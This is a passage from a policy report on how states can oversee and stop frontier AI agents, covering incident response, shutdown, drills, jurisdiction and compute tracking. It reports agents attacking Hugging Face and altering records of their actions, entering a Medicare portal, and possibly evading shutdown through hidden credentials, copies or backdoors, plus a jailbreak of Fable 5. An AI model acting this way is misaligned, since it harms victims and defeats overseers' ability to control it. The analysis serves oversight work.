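| Report | Tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public | Lets others protect themselves |

Much of the advice assumes that the agents may work against their overseers. The agents should have no access to the monitors or logs, and operators should treat agents' output as a possible attack on the monitor. According to the National Law Review, investigators should have people verify key facts and should cross-check with models outside the agent's family. If an incident occurs in training, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

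All of this is voluntary, and the document tells operators to stop agents "rapidly" without defining the word. It also leaves each operator to score the severity of its own incidents, and lists severity scores as an area for future work. Two companies could therefore follow the same advice and respond to the same event at very different speeds. Participants at an earlier NIST workshop warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

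Victims get less help than developers. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He objects that the named monitoring layers leave out the accounts and access tokens through which agents use other companies' services. His firm sells security services, but he is right that victims' own records deserve more attention. An organisation in Services Australia's position can monitor its own logs without the developer's permission.

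The practices may still acquire some legal force. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable care. If they do, a developer that ignored them would find it harder to defend against a negligence claim.

### Rules that software enforces

An alarm usually sounds after an action has begun. Software can instead check each action beforehand and block any that breaks a rule, so nobody has to detect, report or decide anything in the moment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the law itself as the rule. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an independent registry would tie every agent to an identified person or company. Software would check each act against a digital legal document attached to the agent, and against the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. Revoking the agent's authority would work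 as a legal kill switch.

In Lyon, the software could easily enforce a rule that the agent may not refund more than €200 without an employee's approval. A duty to take reasonable care of customers' data is much harder to enforce, because something has to interpret "reasonable". If an AI model interprets it, the model may make the same kinds of error as an AI monitor. Blycha and colleagues list drafting as a limit of their system and empirical validation as an open question. Nobody yet knows how often the system would block lawful acts or allow unlawful ones.

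The paper also lists participants outside the framework as a limitation. An agent that bypasses a website's restrictions is unlikely to present its registration first. AULA could have stopped the Medicare breach if OpenAI's systems had checked the agent's outgoing requests, but a simple list of permitted addresses could have done the same. The registry would be more useful to organisations that want to admit only registered agents, and to anyone who needs to find the company responsible afterwards.

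### The limits of shutdown and rollback

If prevention fails, the remaining options are less precise and more disruptive. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) explains how each can fail. A developer can cut an agent's network connection and cancel its credentials, but the agent may hold others that nobody knows about. The developer can shut down the model, but copies may be running on someone else's machines. The data centre's owner may refuse to act, and a court order takes time. Officials could order network companies to disconnect the building, but they would have to reach every company that serves it.

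Cutting the electricity is the last resort, but in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough. It also assumes that the agent cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere, and concedes that cutting the power would probably fail against one that could.

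Congress is considering the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop an AI system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. It would therefore not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would trigger such a switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the order. A useful law would have to settle both who can order a shutdown and how it would be done.

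Helen Toner says in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that no single switch can solve the problem, but that emergency overrides at several layers would help with some of it. How much they help may depend on how the agents treat people. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, note that the agents at Hugging Face did not treat people as obstacles to overcome. A shutdown that worked on those agents might fail on agents that did.

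Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has done. If the agent in Lyon had been corrupting payment records for six hours, the shop could restore an earlier copy but would lose six hours of genuine orders. It could not recall emails the agent had sent or retrieve data it had stolen. If the agent had planted a hidden way back in before the shop made the copy, restoring the copy would also restore the agent's way in.

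Overseers can also give themselves enough time to intervene by making serious harm take longer. A bank can hold large transfers for a day, and an operator can delay permanent deletions or keep backups where agents cannot reach them. These measures also slow legitimate work, so operators should reserve them for irreversible actions.

### A drill with a stopwatch

Governments have so far mostly rehearsed interventions through discussion. In June 2024, CISA held the first US federal exercise with industry on AI security incidents. It brought together more than 50 experts, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that they spent four hours working through a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. Participants in such an exercise can learn who would call whom, but not how long a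 real shutdown takes.

A live drill could measure all four parts of the response. An independent team would have a developer's agents try to break into a decoy government website, with senior managers' consent but without warning the staff on duty. The team would record when someone noticed, when the news reached a person with authority, when that person gave an order and when the last agent stopped. The drill would also include whichever government mailbox receives such warnings.

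The team should check for itself that the agents have stopped rather than accept the developer's word. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical case in which a military operator sees a stop order confirmed while a second agent keeps issuing instructions through another service. Some of the drill's agents should therefore have copies and spare credentials, and the team should use the decoy site's own records to determine when activity ended. Some drills should take place at night or with a monitor switched off. The team would also count how often staff stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong.

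The team would have to measure the time to serious harm separately. It would let the same models attack an isolated copy of the decoy with nobody trying to stop them, and record how long they took to gain administrator control or reach private records. Suppose the fastest 5% of attacks took less than two hours. If staff stopped the agents within two hours in at least 95% of the drills, people could usually intervene in time against agents like these. The team would have to repeat both measurements for each new frontier model, since a more capable one will probably attack faster. If the response were too slow, the team could use the drill records to find which part to shorten. If the agents did serious harm before even an automatic stop could take effect, the operator would have to restrict the agents' access before starting them.

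## What private ownership and foreign location put out of a state's reach

An official who wanted to run such a drill inside a developer's offices would usually need the developer's permission. The company owns the agents' logs, employs the people who understand them and controls the off-switch. It also decides first whether an event counts as an incident. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set the scope and picked the first transcripts. A government without legal powers over OpenAI would have had to accept similar terms.

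Governments had more control over some earlier dangerous technologies because they had paid for them. The United States built its first atomic bombs in government plants. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the federal government owned all the country's enriched uranium and plutonium, and Congress did not allow private ownership until 1964. Companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide ran some of the plants under contracts that gave officials access to the sites and records. The Pentagon also financed the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew.

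Investors and customers fund frontier AI, so officials have no government contract that would let them see how it is trained. State ownership does not guarantee good oversight. The UK AI Security Institute took three days to notice what its own agents were doing, although it did not then have to ask a company for the logs.

### Laws that take effect on release

Product-safety law traditionally applies once a company puts a product on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what this means for models that a developer uses only in-house. Such a model often runs without the trained refusals that customers encounter. It may be able to change the company's code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Customers, journalists and rivals, who often discover faults in released models, cannot see an internal one.

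Kwon and Casper compared four legal texts from the United States and the European Union. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the US Senate is the weakest on internal use. It would require developers to hand over materials on request, even for models they had not released. However, its main sanction is a ban on deploying without complying, and it defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A developer that never released its best model could therefore ignore a request with little risk of punishment.

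California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also tie their public transparency reports to a model's release, but they have separate rules for internal use. A large developer must explain how it assesses the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could run thousands of agents for a month and maintain that it was still testing.

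The EU's AI Act is harder to interpret. Its rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the EU market. But the Act also covers an AI system that a company puts into service for its own use, and one of its recitals treats a model inside such a system as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that these provisions would cover most models in regular internal use. They do not think a developer could avoid the Act by calling the work research, because the exemption is for systems built solely for scientific purposes. Nobody has tested this reading in court. It is also strongest for systems used inside the EU, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were run by OpenAI from California.

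Even a law that clearly covers internal use may miss gradual changes to a model. Suppose a developer assesses a system in January, retrains it a little every day in February and gives it new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new assessment under the company's own criteria. All three enacted laws give the developer a large say in which changes matter. The quarterly summaries in California and New York would eventually mention the system, but they need not include the test results behind the company's conclusions.

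Regulators can demand records only if they know which company to ask and what to ask for, and they often need the records to find that out. New York will require large developers to register, which will identify the companies but not the models they run internally.

### What governments can now compel

The table lists the main powers in the legal texts. The row for China combines the country's 2023 rules on generative AI with its 2025 rules on reporting network incidents.

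| Power | Trigger | Access | Reporting deadline | Power to halt | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since 2 August 2026 | General-purpose model on the EU market; more duties for the most capable, presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | Documents, information and the Commission's own tests of the model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
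| California SB 53 | Training above $10^{26}$ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Quarterly summaries of internal risks | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating in New York | Registration and quarterly summaries | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
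| China | Generative AI offered to the public in mainland China; network incidents | Training data sources, labelling rules and explanations of algorithms | Four hours for larger network incidents; one hour for critical infrastructure | Authorities can suspend a service or block a foreign one | Fines under cybersecurity and data laws |
| US consumer-protection investigators | Suspected unfair or deceptive practices | Documents, written answers and testimony | None; investigators set a date for each demand | Through a court order or settlement | Court enforcement; fines for breaking an order |

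The EU has by far the strongest written powers over a foreign developer. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. China's rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. Chinese authorities have more power than these rules give them, though, since they have many other ways to put pressure on a company based in China.

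A short deadline helps only if the event counts as an incident. California's law limits a "critical safety incident" to four kinds of event. Three involve death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

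The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and there is no published evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack is a closer case, because some agents altered the records of their actions during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI would have had to judge whether altering the records materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and it could reasonably have argued either way.

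The reports also go to the state where the law applies, not to the victim. Kwon and Casper note that California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Foreign governments are not on that list. Even if OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to California, the Australian government might not have heard about it.

American investigators have broader access than readers may infer from the table. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand any document relevant to a possible unfair or deceptive practice, including the logs of a model that never went on sale. But these investigations cover past conduct that officials already suspect, so they are a poor way to learn about an unknown model.

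In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to report regularly on large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This suggests that a president can compel some disclosure about models in training without a new AI law, though the next president can end the requirement just as easily.

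### The first uses of these powers

The European Commission began talking to the developers before it could compel them. On 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them on the summer's incidents, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Financial Express. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, although a law firm's account gives the date as 29 August.

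That account, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Commission asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose.

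On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and which models had caused them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

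The Commission has not yet used its strongest powers. In September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would take a product away from European customers but would do little about an internal model in California that could still reach European websites.

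Lawyers and politicians also disagree about whether the Act covers agents that misbehave during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Regnier replies that the Commission can enforce them "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* gives both positions.

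The Commission has a reasonable case when the developer also sells models in Europe, because the code of practice requires signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life. Its case is weaker for a separate research model that the developer never intends to sell. Even on Regnier's reading, the Commission could act only after the effects had reached Europe, and it would have no general right to check internal models beforehand.

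A US Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. California has subpoenaed OpenAI. The commission and the state can probably obtain more internal records than any evaluator who depends on an invitation. They are less equipped to judge those records, since consumer-protection lawyers mostly ask whether a company misled or harmed the public. That question could cover OpenAI's statements about its safeguards, but it fits an agent's visit to a foreign government's website much less well.

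### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

The most forceful use of state power over a frontier model in 2026 relied on a law written for other purposes. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they were.

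The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on a Friday and also covered its foreign employees. It gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone. The order caused the suspension but did not itself forbid Americans to use the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls it the first known American use of export controls of this kind and notes that a US official confirmed the order.

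The government withdrew Fable 5 in response to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. If that is right, customers could do the same things with models the government did not withdraw.

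A senior administration official gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release and said the company's dealings with the government had damaged trust. This may explain why officials chose an order over further talks. But neither the official's account nor Anthropic's tests of its own product establish whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than its competitors.

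On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department what evidence and legal basis it had for the order and what the criteria were for restoring access. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had judged them by the same standard. A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

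The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used a letter telling one company that it now needed a licence. The rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the order covered nearly all foreigners. Export law also treats the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its parameters or code, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

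Commerce could reply that a rival can send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that computers run. An engineer can work out the original program from object code with a lot of effort, but the rules do not count showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June.

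Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the public lost access. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Customers regained access on 1 July. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards. It has argued that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set by statute.

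The episode shows that the US government can end public access to a hosted model within hours, but it is much weaker evidence that the government can stop a dangerous agent. Anthropic's American staff could lawfully have kept using both models inside the company, and the order would not have covered an internal agent run by Americans.

### States with no developer on their soil

Most countries host no frontier developer and must deal with one through its home government, its local operations or the courts. They have little say, as the UK found when an American order led to the suspension of Fable 5 and British customers lost access. In response, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*.

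The EU had the same problem despite its legal powers. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to negotiate for months before it could test a Mythos model, because the US government had restricted the model's use abroad. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* quotes a European official who thinks this could happen again. If the EU ordered a developer to grant access and the US ordered it to refuse, the developer would probably obey the government with power over its offices.

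Market access is still the best lever a state has over a foreign developer. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, and the representative must keep documents for the AI Office. That gives regulators someone within reach. A smaller country could make a similar demand, but the developer might leave. It would do better to leave if, for example, complying cost $50 million a year and the country brought it $20 million in annual profit. If ten such countries adopted the same rule and accepted the same paperwork, they would together bring it $200 million in annual profit, and the developer would have a reason to stay.

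Banning the developer's products would also hurt local customers while leaving the country's public websites exposed. OpenAI's agent did not need a customer in Australia to enter the Medicare portal. So a state can use market access to bargain for information, but not to stop an agent abroad.

A victim state can also seek evidence through police cooperation. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which Australia and the United States have joined, police in one country can ask another to preserve electronic evidence quickly. This could prevent a company from deleting an agent's logs while investigators prepare a full request for them. But a White House review group estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer requests for electronic records.

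This kind of help also requires a criminal investigation, and Australia's federal police had not opened one. The convention's offence of illegal access covers intentional acts, so, like national computer-crime laws, it is hard to apply to an agent that acted without instructions. Since 2024 Australian investigators have been able to send orders for some electronic data directly to American service providers, but they may not use those orders to target American persons, which include American companies.

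A treaty could fill the gap in these agreements by committing two governments to warn each other when a developer in one country learns that its agent has entered systems in the other, even if nobody has committed a crime. The governments could also require developers to preserve the logs and let the affected country's investigators send questions through the developer's home regulator. A promise to share warnings would be far easier to negotiate than a limit on development, since both governments would want the warnings.

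### The state as a customer

Governments buy frontier AI as well as regulate it, which gives them influence over developers but also makes them dependent. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, describe the dilemma for armed forces. A state wants private experts who are highly competent, but competent experts are harder to control, and tighter control makes them less effective. They distinguish four ways in which states respond:

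| Method | What the state does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its own experts with a company's | Direct authority over the company |
| Soft regulation | Relies on voluntary codes and flexible contracts | Enforcement |
| Centralised capacity-building | Develops the technology itself | The skills of private experts |
| Hard regulation | Sets binding rules, monitors companies and punishes violations | Some private skill and speed |

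Rapid technological change pushes states towards soft regulation, because officials cannot keep up with private experts. Strong rivalry with other powers makes states want more control. Where both pressures are strong, Johansen and Kruck expect hard regulation. They also expect states to keep changing their approach, because no choice satisfies them. They developed their theory for weapons, but American policy on frontier AI in 2026 looks similarly unsettled. The administration rejected mandatory licences on 2 June, effectively withdrew a model ten days later and signed a voluntary accord in September.

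The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can punish a supplier even when it fails to change the supplier's terms. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would also discourage military contractors from using its products. Anthropic challenged the government in court.

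The government could refuse to buy from Anthropic, but that gave it no better access to the company's models, and it still needed the company's expertise. Anthropic says it worked closely with several parts of the government on AI security from about April. Some people will see the dispute as a private company improperly limiting an elected government, and others as a useful check on military power. Either way, the dispute was about what the state could do with the model. If the Pentagon had won, it would have gained a more compliant supplier but learned nothing more about what Anthropic's agents did inside the company.

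A purchasing contract can address that problem if officials write it to do so. An Australian department could require developers that sell to it to report within three days if one of their agents, including an internal one, enters a government system, and to keep the logs for a year. This needs no new law, and a seller who objected would have to explain why. But the state must be willing to change suppliers when a developer breaks the terms, and it can be sure of being able to switch only if its systems can run on more than one company's models.

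### What a statute could change

A developer's home state could remove most of the legal obstacles by statute. It could apply its rules to a model once the model does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive systems or runs without its usual safeguards. Kwon and Casper suggest these tests but admit that regulators would depend on companies to report such uses honestly. They also suggest a limit on the total compute a company uses to run a model, which is easier to check but may not match the risk. A law could combine these criteria and require the developer to register any heavily used model, whatever the developer called the work.

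The law could then require developers to give officials a current list of their most capable internal models, and the underlying test results along with the summaries. It could define an incident by what an agent did, such as entering an outside system without permission, so that developers would not have to judge the risk of a catastrophe before reporting the incident. It could also require developers to search their logs, warn foreign victims directly and stop an internal model when a regulator orders it. Protecting employees who report violations would help officials find models missing from the list.

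A state with no developer in its territory can write all of this into its own law, but can enforce that law only against companies that want to sell or have property there. To reach other companies, it needs help from the state where they are based. California, for example, could add foreign governments to the list of those who may receive incident reports from its officials.

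## Do chips and data centres give states a lasting point of control?

A state that cannot reach a developer may still be able to control the equipment the developer needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory they use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments acting together could track every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre, or halt production as a last resort.

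### Why compute attracts regulators

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for regulating compute. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models almost for free, but not chips. A large training run takes thousands of chips and a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can refuse to sell to a particular buyer, and anyone with the right records can count the operations the chips perform.

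The count is simple arithmetic. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second. The chips do useful work 40% of the time and otherwise mostly wait for data. The total is

$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3 \times 10^{26}$$

This run would pass the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in about three days, and the $10^{26}$ in California's law in about a month.

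A regulator would have to check the developer's figures. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do this. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters. The developer would keep enough records to show inspectors which training run had produced each snapshot, and governments would monitor the supply chain so that nobody could amass a large stock of untracked chips. Ordinary consumer devices would be exempt.

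Rival states may not trust the same chips to keep accurate records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the internet instead. This provides raw evidence of how the chips were used, but inspectors would still have to work out whether that use broke a rule.

### How better methods erode a threshold

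Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today will take about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in two years.

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Its range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to an annual gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year. Both estimates predate the models of 2026. The table shows what each rate would mean for a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today, using the same chips as before.

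| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{26}$ | 32,000 |
| 1.8 times | $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 9,900 |
| 3 times | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 3,600 |
| 4 times | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 2,000 |
| 5.3 times | $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 1,100 |

Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can usually detect a facility with about 10,000 chips if nobody has tried to hide it, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the same training run would fit into a building with just under 10,000 chips within two years.

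Small developers may not benefit this much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the past gains it could explain came from a design change that helps large models far more than small ones. If that pattern continues, a group with a few thousand chips would fall further behind than the table suggests.

Developers can also get around a threshold without a better method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a company could train a large model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays under the limit. Anthony Aguirre's proposal, explained in Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*, would close this loophole by counting the compute behind both models, but a regulator would still have to know that the larger model existed.

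Legislators are under pressure to both raise and lower compute thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to $10^{26}$, because frontier training has grown so much that $10^{25}$ may cover too many models. But to keep covering a particular dangerous ability, the EU would have to lower its threshold as developers needed less compute to train a model with that ability. A single threshold cannot meet both needs, so it works better for deciding which developers to examine than which models are safe.

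### What each kind of check reveals

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. The methods a treaty would need most are generally the least developed, and the ones officials could use now depend heavily on cooperation.

Reporting by cloud providers is among the most developed options for oversight. Providers already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. Software that analyses such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. The records do not cover developers that own their data centres. A customer can also divide a job between several providers, so that none of them sees the whole job.

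The United States extended the duties of data centres abroad on 19 November, when a new export rule took effect. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that companies from China or certain other countries will get remote access to a large amount of computing power there, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed above, those chips would take over a year to reach $10^{25}$ operations, so the rule applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model.

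Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule may require suppliers to identify their customers' customers. This could reveal a lot about who uses American chips abroad. But the rule concerns access by particular foreign companies, and it does not show the US government what an American developer's agents do in the United States.

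A chip register would list every advanced chip, its owner and its location, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari thinks a register could be achieved soon because so few factories make these chips. The research group Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. But the facilities Epoch has identified hold only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

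Chips that have already left the factory would be the hardest for a new register to cover. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that some are reaching countries where American law forbids them, including China. In May the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Informants are useful because people have to transport, install and maintain the chips.

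On-chip attestation lets a chip prove its identity with a digital certificate, which Nvidia builds into each of its data-centre processors. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects data such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with the certificate and sends them to Nvidia. The network delay helps establish where the chip is. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light and a smuggler can only slow the reply down.

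In March, the American semiconductor industry's trade group called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Congressional leaders have agreed to add the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips, to the annual defence bill. In early December, Congress still had to pass that bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

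CSET supports combining these location checks with inspections but thinks their shortcomings have received too little attention. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that tracking features could give hackers a new way in. This risk is real, but hackers could do less harm with a feature that only reports a chip's location than with one that can switch the chip off. The act would not let officials disable a smuggled chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting.

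Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show how it is being used. A chip could in principle count its own operations, and Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them to help find faults, not to prevent owners from falsifying the counts. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 400-fold in five and a half years, the shortest time in which that estimate has the meters becoming common.

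Inspectors need no new technology to visit a data centre, count the chips, compare them with the register and examine the records of what ran on them. They can also cut open a sample of chips to look for tampering. A government could probably alter a few chips but not thousands, so Ansari argues that the hardware only needs to make tampering detectable, not impossible.

Inspections take a lot of labour, and inspectors can visit only buildings they know about. The March version of the Chip Security Act allowed "periodic" audits as one way to comply. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company expecting a visit could move the evidence beforehand. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

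Power monitoring can help find undeclared data centres. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts continuously and need large cooling equipment, which satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a shipping container.

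Many other places use a lot of electricity around the clock, including factories, hospitals and at least 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake one of these for an AI training site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a data centre with as many as 100,000 chips.

Monitors may one day have to look for training that is spread across many places. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on several continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. One project needed to synchronise its computers only once every 38 minutes. These models are much smaller than frontier ones, and nobody knows whether the method can keep up with frontier training.

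### Why running a model is harder to see than training it

Training a frontier model ties up thousands of closely linked chips for weeks. Running the finished model takes far fewer, and they need not be in the same building. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token it writes. It needs about two operations per parameter, or $2 \times 10^{11}$ per token. A server with eight of the chips described earlier, running at 10% of full speed, could then produce

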